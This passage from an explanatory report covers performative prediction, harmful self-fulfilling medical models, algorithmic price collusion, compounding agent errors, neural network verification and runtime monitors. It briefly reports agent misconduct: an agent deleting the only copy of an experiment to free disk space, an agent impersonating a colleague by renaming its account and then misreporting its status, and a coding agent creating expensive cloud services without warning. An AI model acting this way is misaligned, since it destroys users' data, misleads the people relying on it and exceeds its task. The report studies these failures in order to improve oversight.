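Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the bank's squared error, γ and β are both 2, so retraining converges if ε < 1. The default rate moves by half a point for each point of prediction, so ε is ½. The gap to 20% therefore halves each year, from 10 points to 5, 2.5 and 1.25.

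If the environment reacts too strongly to forecasts, retraining can move them away from a correct one. Suppose a traffic app's forecast that a road will be 50% full would come true, but each extra point in the forecast reduces traffic by 1.5 points. A forecast of 52% then leads to a road that is 47% full. If retraining makes each result the next forecast, forecasting 47% leads to 54.5%, and forecasting 54.5% leads to 43.25%, so the forecasts swing further from 50% each time.

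The theorem also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. In real environments, the distribution also depends on earlier deployments. If the refund agent's developer restored an old version, customers would still know the wording that used to work.

Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) removes the limit on how strongly people may react to predictions. If predictions affect outcomes but not inputs, and the outcomes are bounded, a learner can always find accurate predictions efficiently, although it may have to randomize them. But these predictions may be the worst available. Suppose an airline collapses with whatever probability a famous analyst announces, because customers stop booking. Announcing 50% would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. Announcing 0% would also be perfectly calibrated, but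 it would score 0, the best possible, and save the airline.

### Measuring the response

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two ways borrowers might respond to the bank's model. Higher interest can make them default, which the bank might handle by predicting a separate default rate for each interest rate. Borrowers can also change the financial details the model uses, such as their payment patterns. This is harder to handle because it breaks the correlations the model learned.

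To predict how borrowers respond to interest rates, the bank needs more than a record of who defaulted. At the stable point, it predicts a 20% default rate and observes one. This would happen if borrowers responded as in the example, but also if 20% of them would default at any interest rate. If the bank lowered its prediction to 10%, the default rate would be 15% in the first case and 20% in the second.

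Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that such cases are generally impossible to tell apart if every applicant with the same details received the same prediction. One solution is to add some randomness to the predictions. If the bank treats a random half of its applicants as 10% risks and the other half as 20% risks, it will see default rates of 15% and 20%. The default rate therefore rises by half a percentage point for each point added to the prediction. The bank can also learn the response if its predictions come in coarse steps, because nearly identical applicants on either side of a cutoff then get different predictions. In either case, it has to keep a record of what it predicted.

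The method assumes that a prediction affects only the person it is about. That is reasonable for interest on a loan, but not for a refund, since a customer who gets one can tell thousands of others on a forum.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In medicine, a model can look more accurate because it has harmed people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital reserves it for the patients most likely to live another six months. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse prognosis, so they no longer get it. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

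The figures in this table are invented.

| Tumor growth | Patients | Predicted survival | Survival when everyone is treated | Survival when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fast | 100 | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model gets better at telling survivors from non-survivors. The usual measure of this, the AUC, rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups now differ more. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half.

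The harm does show up in the model's calibration, which is how well its predictions match the actual rates. The model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 30% survive. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has changed treatment only where the treatment makes no difference, so any useful model loses calibration too. If radiotherapy had been shortening the lives of patients with fast-growing tumors, stopping it might have raised their survival to 65%. The predictions would again be wrong and the AUC would fall, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

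Retraining doesn't solve this. A model retrained on the new records would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, and that prediction would be correct for as long as the hospital refused to treat them. The 30% is the same kind of stable point as the bank's 20%.

The proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. In simulations, some models caused harm while their AUC rose, even without extreme treatment effects. These results show that monitoring a model's accuracy is not enough to detect harm, but they don't show how often such harm has occurred in hospitals. The paper recommends randomly giving some caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

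Acting on a prediction can also prevent people from collecting evidence that it is wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model that decides who may receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors withhold ECMO from everyone with a predicted survival below 10%, later improvements in the treatment could make it worthwhile for some of these patients without anyone noticing. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a self-fulfilling prediction need not change the outcome. Some patients die because doctors withheld treatment, but would have died even with it. The records don't distinguish these deaths from those that treatment would have prevented, so they can't be used to measure the size of the model's effect.

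### Competitors that adapt

A company's competitors may use adaptive programs of their own. Two sellers' fixed pricing rules drove up the price of the million-dollar book about flies. Programs that learn from experience can raise prices more subtly, by finding that undercutting each other is unprofitable.

Assad and colleagues studied this at German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the evidence, reports that adoption raised margins by about 9% at stations with competitors and had no effect at local monopolies. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by about 28% if both adopted the software but did not change if only one did.

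A station owner who tried the software while the rival across the road still set prices by hand might therefore have found that it had no effect. That result would have been accurate, but it would have poorly predicted what would happen once the rival bought the software too. Testing more prices would not have helped, because the tests would not have shown what the rival would do.

These results may not carry over to other markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still dispute how large the threat is elsewhere. In the simulations of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), prices stayed above the competitive level only when two sellers used the same algorithm from one particular family. Pairs of different algorithms rarely kept prices high.

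People can also stop pricing algorithms from keeping prices high. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The algorithms kept prices high when they played each other, but participants often overrode them or undercut a rival's algorithm, which discouraged others from adopting one. The study suggests that the experiment could understate the risk of high prices in real markets, where firms that believe the algorithms are profitable would be more likely to adopt them. Forecasting the effect of a pricing program would require knowing which programs competitors will use, how many competitors will adopt them, and how often their staff will intervene.

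### How errors build up over a trajectory

An agent also has to deal with the results of its own earlier steps, such as files it has changed and messages it has sent. In the simplest model of a long task, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable would complete it about 90% of the time.

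But errors often cluster, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong on average, and its errors come in runs of ten. A 100-step task then averages only 0.1 runs of errors, so about 90% of tasks contain none. An agent with the same per-step reliability but independent errors succeeds only 37% of the time, so per-step reliability alone is not enough to forecast success.

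In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In the programming and computer-use runs, where every step had a label, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

Clustering matters less if the agent can recover from its errors. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. If that rate applied to the agent with 99% reliability and independent errors, its success rate over 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 56%.

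Whether agents recovered from their mistakes depended on the task and on how much feedback the environment gave. Programming agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment's feedback exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer were more likely to notice an error but had too little feedback to fix it. An agent's recovery rate in a test with clear error messages may therefore be too optimistic a forecast for work where mistakes produce no visible sign.

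An agent can recover from a problem and still cause damage. In one run, an agent that needed disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

Feedback also has to affect what an agent decides. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence against the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases none of them acted on it. Only 35 runs could have been recovered just by returning the agent to its state before the fault. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

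One agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent would not have changed the account's name back.

The evidence on how success declines with task length is mixed. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. With a constant error rate, it would have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The average over all ten models in the study, however, fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same calculation predicts about 34%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that average accuracy per step falls from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This need not mean that agents become less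 capable during a run, because many late errors may result from earlier ones.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful starting assumption rather than a confirmed law. It finds that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. A forecaster who needs the success rate on 100-step tasks should therefore measure it on tasks of that length if possible, instead of extrapolating from single steps.

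### World models as predictors of effects

Instead of waiting for mistakes, an agent can use a world model to predict the results of its actions beforehand. The agent proposes several actions, the world model predicts what each would lead to, and the agent takes the one with the best predicted result. (World models can also serve as premises in formal proofs.)

This kind of lookahead has improved agents' results. WebDreamer, an agent that uses a language model to predict the result of each click, raised the success rate on a set of web tasks from 26.0% to 37.0%. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many other examples. In one, a model with 33 billion parameters that searched through simulated moves beat GPT-4 on block-stacking puzzles. In another, a language model translated the rules of games into code, and a search using that code matched or beat Gemini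 2.5 Pro in most of the games.

An environment's responses are easier to predict when its rules are fixed. Li and colleagues report that trained world models can predict the next state in simple text games with about 99% accuracy. Predictions become less reliable the more steps ahead they cover. On computer tasks, one system's predictions were useful for only about three steps, even when it could consult tutorials. A prediction can also be almost entirely right but useless for deciding what to do, for example if it describes a shopping page correctly except for the one product the agent needs.

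Even a perfect world model may not help if the agent uses it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that can interpret images on two grid puzzles, a room-navigation task and a robot-arm task. Each agent could try out an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it for real. Six of the nine models did worse on average with this option than without it, two did slightly better, and one stayed the same. The table shows five of the nine.

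| Model | Success without simulation | Success with optional simulation | Share of tasks in which it used the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 100% |

Forcing the agents to simulate each action before taking it made average results even worse. Some agents kept replanning without making progress. Others misread the simulation results or simulated only the action they already favored. For questions about images, the world model was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it, and average scores barely changed.

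All of these models are now old, and GPT-5 did benefit in some tasks. Its success rate in one of the grid puzzles rose from 77% to 89%. The study is therefore weak evidence about what today's best agents can do with a simulator, but it shows that accuracy alone does not determine how useful a world model is to an agent.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) examines why lookahead sometimes helps. The researchers used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores in which a planning program can calculate the best action exactly. At each of 1,590 decisions, a language model rated four possible actions, one of which was impossible at that moment. The researchers changed only the text that accompanied each action. This table shows the percentage of decisions in which the model chose a best action.

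| Text with each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Generic text of the same length as the simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own simulation of the result | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| True results attached to the wrong actions | 56.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |

The models used the text, since true results helped and misplaced ones hurt. Giving the models their own simulations made no significant difference. Whether an action was possible at all mattered most, and Llama-8B's simulations described 86% of the impossible actions as successful. The two larger models made this mistake about a quarter of the time, but the impossible actions they identified correctly were mostly ones they would have avoided anyway. Llama-8B improved by 5.0 points when given Qwen-27B's simulations, which contained knowledge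 it lacked.

In complete games, however, simulating each action raised Qwen-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, about the same as showing it the true results (88.8%). Yet when the agent followed a prediction about where to find an object it needed, the object was there only 32% of the time. Reminding the agent what it had last seen in each place, without any prediction, raised success to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the simulations helped mainly by restating what the agent already knew at the moment it had to choose. Gemma-31B also improved, from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it did as well (77.6%) when it took its first choice without rating alternatives.

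This may explain WebDreamer's gain. Earlier experiments compared agents with and without simulations, so they could not separate the value of the predictions from that of the extra text about each action. The explanation is untested for web tasks, since Chen and Chen studied one predictable game, small models and predictions only one step ahead. Still, an agent's higher success rate doesn't prove that its world model predicts effects accurately. To check that, a developer should compare the predictions with what happened, especially on details that would change the agent's decision.

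That comparison is harder to make when the environment includes people. Developers often use a language model to simulate the user, but Li and colleagues report that these simulated users are too cooperative. When researchers replaced a GPT-4o-based simulated user with a model trained on 384,000 real conversations, agents' success rates dropped sharply. The replacement is probably more realistic, but it is still a model of how people behaved in past conversations.

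## What a formal proof about a learned system guarantees

A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, while a test covers only the cases someone runs. For a neural network, a proof usually shows that every input in one stated set produces an output in another. In the formula for effects, this makes P(y | x) zero for every input x in the first set and every output y outside the second. The result does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it holds under any distribution shift that keeps the inputs inside the first set. To cover effects, the proof also needs a mathematical description of how the world responds to the outputs.

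### Proving a bound step by step

Many neural networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. A very small network of this type is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose a developer wants to prove that y stays between 0 and 1 for every x from 0 to 2. The quickest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value that each part can take:

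- ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2.
- x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the claim. The lower bound combines the smallest value of the first part, which requires x = 0, with the largest value of the second, which requires x = 2.

The developer can get exact bounds by splitting the range at x = 1, where the second ReLU switches on. From 0 to 1, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 1. From 1 to 2, both ReLUs are on, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. This proves the claim for every x in the range. Splitting works because it fixes each ReLU as on or off, which turns the network into an ordinary linear formula. (Interval arithmetic alone would still give 0 to 2 for the second half, because it ignores the fact that the two x's cancel.)

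Each ReLU that could be either on or off can double the number of cases to check, so a network with n of them may need 2ⁿ cases. For 300 ReLUs, that number has 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. Its algorithm avoids splitting most ReLUs into two cases. It temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output disagree, repairs the mismatch, and splits the ReLU only after repairing it five times. In the paper's experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

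### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, which had 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 30 in 2026. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a required property and a time limit. The 2026 winner among 13 tools, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Like the method above, it calculates bounds and splits the problem where they are too loose, but its bounds are much tighter than simple intervals.

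The table shows how varied the problems are.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller combined with a model of its flight | 275 | The drone's motion is stable within a region | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice obeys a given rule | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predictor of power-grid settings | 4,000–680,000 | Violations of the grid's limits stay within a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
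| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if any pixels change by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if selected pixels change slightly | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved every property of VGG16 but left 77 transformer problems unsettled, even though the transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters. One reason is that the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer problems, had already removed the ones that simple methods could solve.

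These transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so the results are weak evidence about large language models. The networks in the competition that come closest to a chatbot are a pair with about 4,000 parameters each. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. A separate language model, which the proof does not cover, first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The tools then check a box in this 30-dimensional space that contains several rewordings of the same sentence. The winner proved 418 of these properties and disproved 662. But a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording nobody thought of may fall outside it.

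Covering a larger set of inputs usually lowers accuracy. One network, from a group trained to be easy to verify, labeled 83.5% of small test photos correctly. For 66.0% of the photos, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the correct label would stay the same under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel. For a network in the group trained for changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Each proof covers only one test photo and slightly altered versions of it, so a photo taken after release needs its own proof.

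Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, points out that a learned model is meant to work on the data it will encounter in use, not on all possible data, so a proof about the model has to specify what that data will be like. The specification may rest on the same assumptions that went into building the model, and if those assumptions are wrong, the proof will contain the same mistake. Wing suggests checking the specification separately with statistical methods, or starting with one small enough for a person to inspect and then refining it.

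The tools also make mistakes. A correct answer in the competition earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its two developers used an AI coding agent to write most of it over two months.

These counts may miss some errors, because the organizers generally learn that a claimed proof is wrong only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported that all 200 transformer properties hold, 77 more than the winner could prove. It received full marks because no tool found a counterexample, but the organizers penalized 7 of its 72 answers on another set of problems. They want every tool to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

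Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. As a result, Ladner and colleagues warn, the verdict on a borderline case can depend on details of the software running the network.

### Advice that obeys the rules and still leads to collisions

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because this might be too large for certified aircraft computers, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: carry on, or turn left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which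 network to use.

Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about two in a million for that mix of encounters. The simulations could not rule out bad advice in an encounter that nobody had simulated.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the networks: one on all 45, three on 36 to 42 networks each, and six on a single network each. Seven held in every check that finished, two failed, and the check of the remaining one ran out of time. For example, they proved for 42 networks that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never outputs the advice to carry on.

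One failure exposed a fault in a network, which gave advice inconsistent with the original table. The researchers planned to retrain it. The other failure is a small example of a requirement gap. It came from the property itself, which required that carrying on never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and much slower. Thirty-five networks broke this rule, but the researchers later decided that the behavior was acceptable. The networks strongly favor repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may be told to keep turning.

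These proofs used to be slow. Checking one property on 41 networks took more than four and a half days of computing, and the checks on the other four timed out. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each. At least 35 of the 47 violations they found were of the rule the researchers no longer insist on.

None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will stay apart, a question Katz and colleagues left to later work. An aircraft that always turns when another is straight ahead could turn the wrong way, or turn correctly and then receive different advice a second later.

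Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether an aircraft following the networks' advice could ever reach an unsafe state, which they defined as one where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. This is a closed-loop question because each turn changes the distances and angles that the networks receive next.

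The analysis requires a model of the environment, and the one used here is deliberately favorable. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each new instruction exactly and immediately.

To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to a network. A computer can then run the network on each rounded state, without analyzing its ReLUs at all. This works for networks of any size or type, but only if they have few inputs. The search then runs backward:

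1. Divide all the unsafe states into small groups.
2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from those states.

If no earlier states remain, no path from ordinary flight leads to that group of collisions. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found such a path. The path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found cases in which the original, unrounded system also has collisions.

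| | Katz and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a single piece of advice obey a rule? | Can aircraft that follow the advice collide? |
| Environment model | None | Equations of flight under ideal conditions |
| Method | Look for an input that breaks the rule | Work backward from every unsafe state |
| Answer | Seven of ten properties held wherever the search finished | Yes |

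The favorable assumptions make this answer more convincing. Another aircraft can fly straight in reality, so a collision under these conditions is a fault in the advice. A proof of safety would have been weaker evidence, because it would not have covered sensor errors, delays or an intruder that turns. Bak and Tran did prove safety by limiting the aircraft's own speed more strictly, but that proof applies to the version with rounding. They did not estimate how often the collisions would happen, and the networks are an early prototype.

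### Why the environment is hard to specify

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) uses the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, a much more complex environment than two aircraft in an empty sky. A verification program needs descriptions of the system, its environment and the property to prove. It then reports whether the property holds, usually with a counterexample if it doesn't. The car's environment is especially hard to describe because it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. A model that includes other cars, traffic lights and rain could still leave out a police officer waving drivers through a red light.

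Engineers who verify ordinary software often handle uncertainty by modeling an environment that can do more than the real one. A system that is safe against every behavior in the model is also safe in the real environment, provided that the model includes every real behavior. For a car, however, this caution can make the proof useless. Suppose the model allows a pedestrian to appear one meter in front of the car at any moment. A car that brakes at 7 meters per second squared can stop in that distance only from speeds up to √(2 × 7 × 1) ≈ 3.7 meters per second, or about 13 kilometers per hour, even with no reaction time. The verifier would reject any car that drives faster, even on an empty motorway. Seshia and colleagues warn that such models produce too many false alarms to be useful.

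The engineers can reduce the false alarms by ruling out some behavior, but then they have to predict how people will behave. They might assume that pedestrians never step into the road within ten meters of a moving car, which is usually true. Or they could learn a model of pedestrians or drivers from data. Seshia and colleagues had built driver models this way, from experiments with people in driving simulators. They argue that a proof should carry a learned model's uncertainty through to the conclusion, because the model's accuracy depends on the data and on which features its designers chose.

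A self-driving car needs to recognize pedestrians, but nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show one. One solution is to specify the behavior of the whole car instead, for example that it must keep a minimum distance from every object. This requirement is easy to state without mentioning pixels, but proving that the car meets it still requires a description of how objects in the world produce images in the camera.

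One approach is to include a learned image generator in the system being verified. In a set of competition problems about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, the tools verify a single network that combines a generator and a controller. The generator receives the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers that represent everything else that might vary in the image. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools settled all 60 problems. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but an image from a real camera may not be one of them. For example, the proofs would not cover an image of a truck parked on the taxiway if the two numbers were not enough to represent it.

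### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending formal proofs from outputs to effects for AI systems in general. Its approach has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

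In the ACAS Xu example, the world model is the equations of flight, the specification is the 500-foot limit, and the verifier is the backward search. The proposal is to build the same three parts for far more capable systems in far more complicated environments.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs work on symbols and fully stated rules, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a computer could reason from. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. These requirements are a serious obstacle to proving safety against the threats that most worry people. Proving that a new molecule will harm nobody, for example, would require a world model that describes the human body in great detail.

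The proposal partly anticipates this objection. Its guarantees are explicitly relative to the world model, and it aims for quantitative ones, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. A model can therefore leave out detail if it compensates with conservative assumptions or a realistic allowance for uncertainty, just as Bak and Tran found collisions without needing a theory of turbulence.

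But an upper limit on the probability of harm has to include the chance that the world model is wrong. If A stands for the assumption that the model is adequate, then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm and A) + P(not A)

Suppose a verifier proves that a system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure if its model of the environment is adequate, but there is a 1% chance that the model has left out something important. The overall bound on the chance of failure is then about 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly lower it because almost all of it comes from the possible omission. To reduce the bound substantially, the developer would need better evidence about the model, which has to come from observing the world. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest against the hope of near-certainty about a complicated environment, and much weaker against a proof for a narrow system whose environment engineers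 have measured well.

Most progress since 2024 has been of this narrow kind. In the 2026 competition's drone problems, for example, the network to be verified contains the flight dynamics as well as the controller, so the tools can prove a statement about the drone's motion instead of about a single command. But these dynamics are a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of a drone that moves in two dimensions. Another set of problems covers simple control tasks with two to six variables, and three tools settled all 12 of them.

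Researchers have proposed ways to verify agents in open environments but have few results so far. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) finds that current methods for verifying an agent while it learns have at least one of three limitations: they need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, they need to know the environment's full dynamics, or they do not scale to large problems. One existing technique keeps every world model that fits the data so far and accepts a change in the agent's behavior only if all of them predict an improvement. This technique needs a lot of data and has worked mainly in small settings.

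Delgrange proposes that agents learn world models and verify them continuously. A language model would describe an unfamiliar environment as a program, and a verifier would look for violations of the specification. The agent would then act, collect new data and revise the program.

In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that relies only on the world model would make the same mistake. Delgrange therefore wants each part of the model to carry a measure of its reliability, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. This would help with places the robot has seldom visited, but less with a familiar corridor where forklifts later start driving.

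### Where proofs cover the effect that matters

For some systems, the output is nearly the whole of the effect that people want to predict, as with the computer-checked mathematics discussed earlier.

Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for a processor, are another example. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, comes with a computer-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original prescribes. The proof relies on formal descriptions of C and the processor. These descriptions are long, but they can be written down because people designed both the language and the processor.

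Seshia and colleagues point out that the classic successes of verification, such as the protocols that keep a processor's copies of data consistent, have the advantage of a clearly defined interface with their environment. Wing lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use formal verification. Krentsel and colleagues also cite real systems with formal proofs, including seL4 (the core of an operating system) and IronFleet (a project that verified programs running across several computers).

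These proofs are about conventional software and hardware, but they can also make AI systems more predictable. If an AI agent writes a program and a checker accepts a proof that the program is correct, the guarantee applies whatever network wrote it, so nobody has to analyze the network's parameters. The developer can then forecast that no unproved program will reach the customer, even without knowing how often the agent will write a bad one. The requirement gap and the model gap remain, however.

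### Monitoring the assumptions

While a system is running, a developer can use a program called a runtime monitor to check whether the environment is behaving as assumed, instead of trying to prove that it always will. Seshia and colleagues suggest looking for assumptions that are strong enough to guarantee the property and simple enough for the system to monitor.

An aircraft operating under the stricter version of Bak and Tran's assumptions could monitor its own speed and whether the intruder is flying straight. As long as both assumptions hold, the proof about the version with rounding still applies. If the intruder starts to turn, the monitor can report that the guarantee no longer applies, though it cannot restore it. A proof monitored this way is more useful than one whose users never learn that its assumptions have failed.

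Engineers can also generate a monitor from a formal description, which reduces the risk of errors in writing it. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists a tool that did this for an autonomous rover, using formal descriptions of both the robot and the monitor. A runtime monitor is verified if engineers have proved that it detects every violation of a stated condition. This proof is usually much easier than one about the learned system, because the monitor can be a short program with a few simple rules.

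The system also needs a safe fallback for when the monitor raises an alarm. A warehouse robot can often stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. The alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work, so the developer needs a second proof that the system can still reach safety from any state in which the monitor may raise the alarm. That proof relies on its own environment model. The monitor can also check only what its sensors measure. It would not detect a forklift behind a wall, or a change that no one had thought to include among the assumptions.

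Some monitors check the system's outputs instead, and block any that break a rule. Suppose the shop from the earlier example normally pays about $65,000 a day in legitimate refunds. It could place a small program between the agent and the payment service that sends a refund request to a clerk if paying it would push the day's automatic refunds above $80,000. If every automatic payment has to pass through this program, the developer can prove that the agent will never pay out more than $80,000 in a day, whatever customers write and whatever mistakes the agent makes.

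This guarantee covers money leaving the shop, so it is much closer to a guarantee about effects than a limit on what the agent may write would be. But in the month when the faulty wording spread, the agent's wrong approvals came to $200,000, or about $6,700 a day. Total refunds would have been around $71,700 a day, so the monitor would not have stopped any of them. The shop could lower the limit to $70,000, but then clerks would have to handle the excess on every busy day. A rule that blocked only undeserved refunds would avoid this, but the monitor would then have to determine which customers are owed money, which is the job the shop bought the agent to do.

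## Testing agents in realistic environments

A developer who can't prove how an agent will affect a business can let the agent run a real or simulated one and observe the results. The test produces whole trajectories, so it includes the environment's responses, which tests of single answers leave out. The results predict real effects only as well as the test environment resembles the real one. But more realistic environments cost more and are harder to reset, and agents can do real damage in them.

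### What the test needs

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of coding agents' failures, describes a failure that most tests would have missed. A developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a 35-megabyte dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, duplicated other services and gave no warning about the price. The work looked finished, but six months later the developer received a bill for $2,400, when a suitable setup would have cost about $30. To catch this, a test would need to include a cloud provider that charges for whatever the agent creates, and to keep running after the agent had stopped.

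A realistic test of the shop's refund agent would start with the tools the agent will have after release: the order records, the mail system and the payment service, with the same permissions and error messages. A language model can simulate some of these tools, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation. The data in the tools has to persist. If the agent refunds an order on Monday, the records must still show the refund when the customer writes again on Friday, or the test can't reveal double payments.

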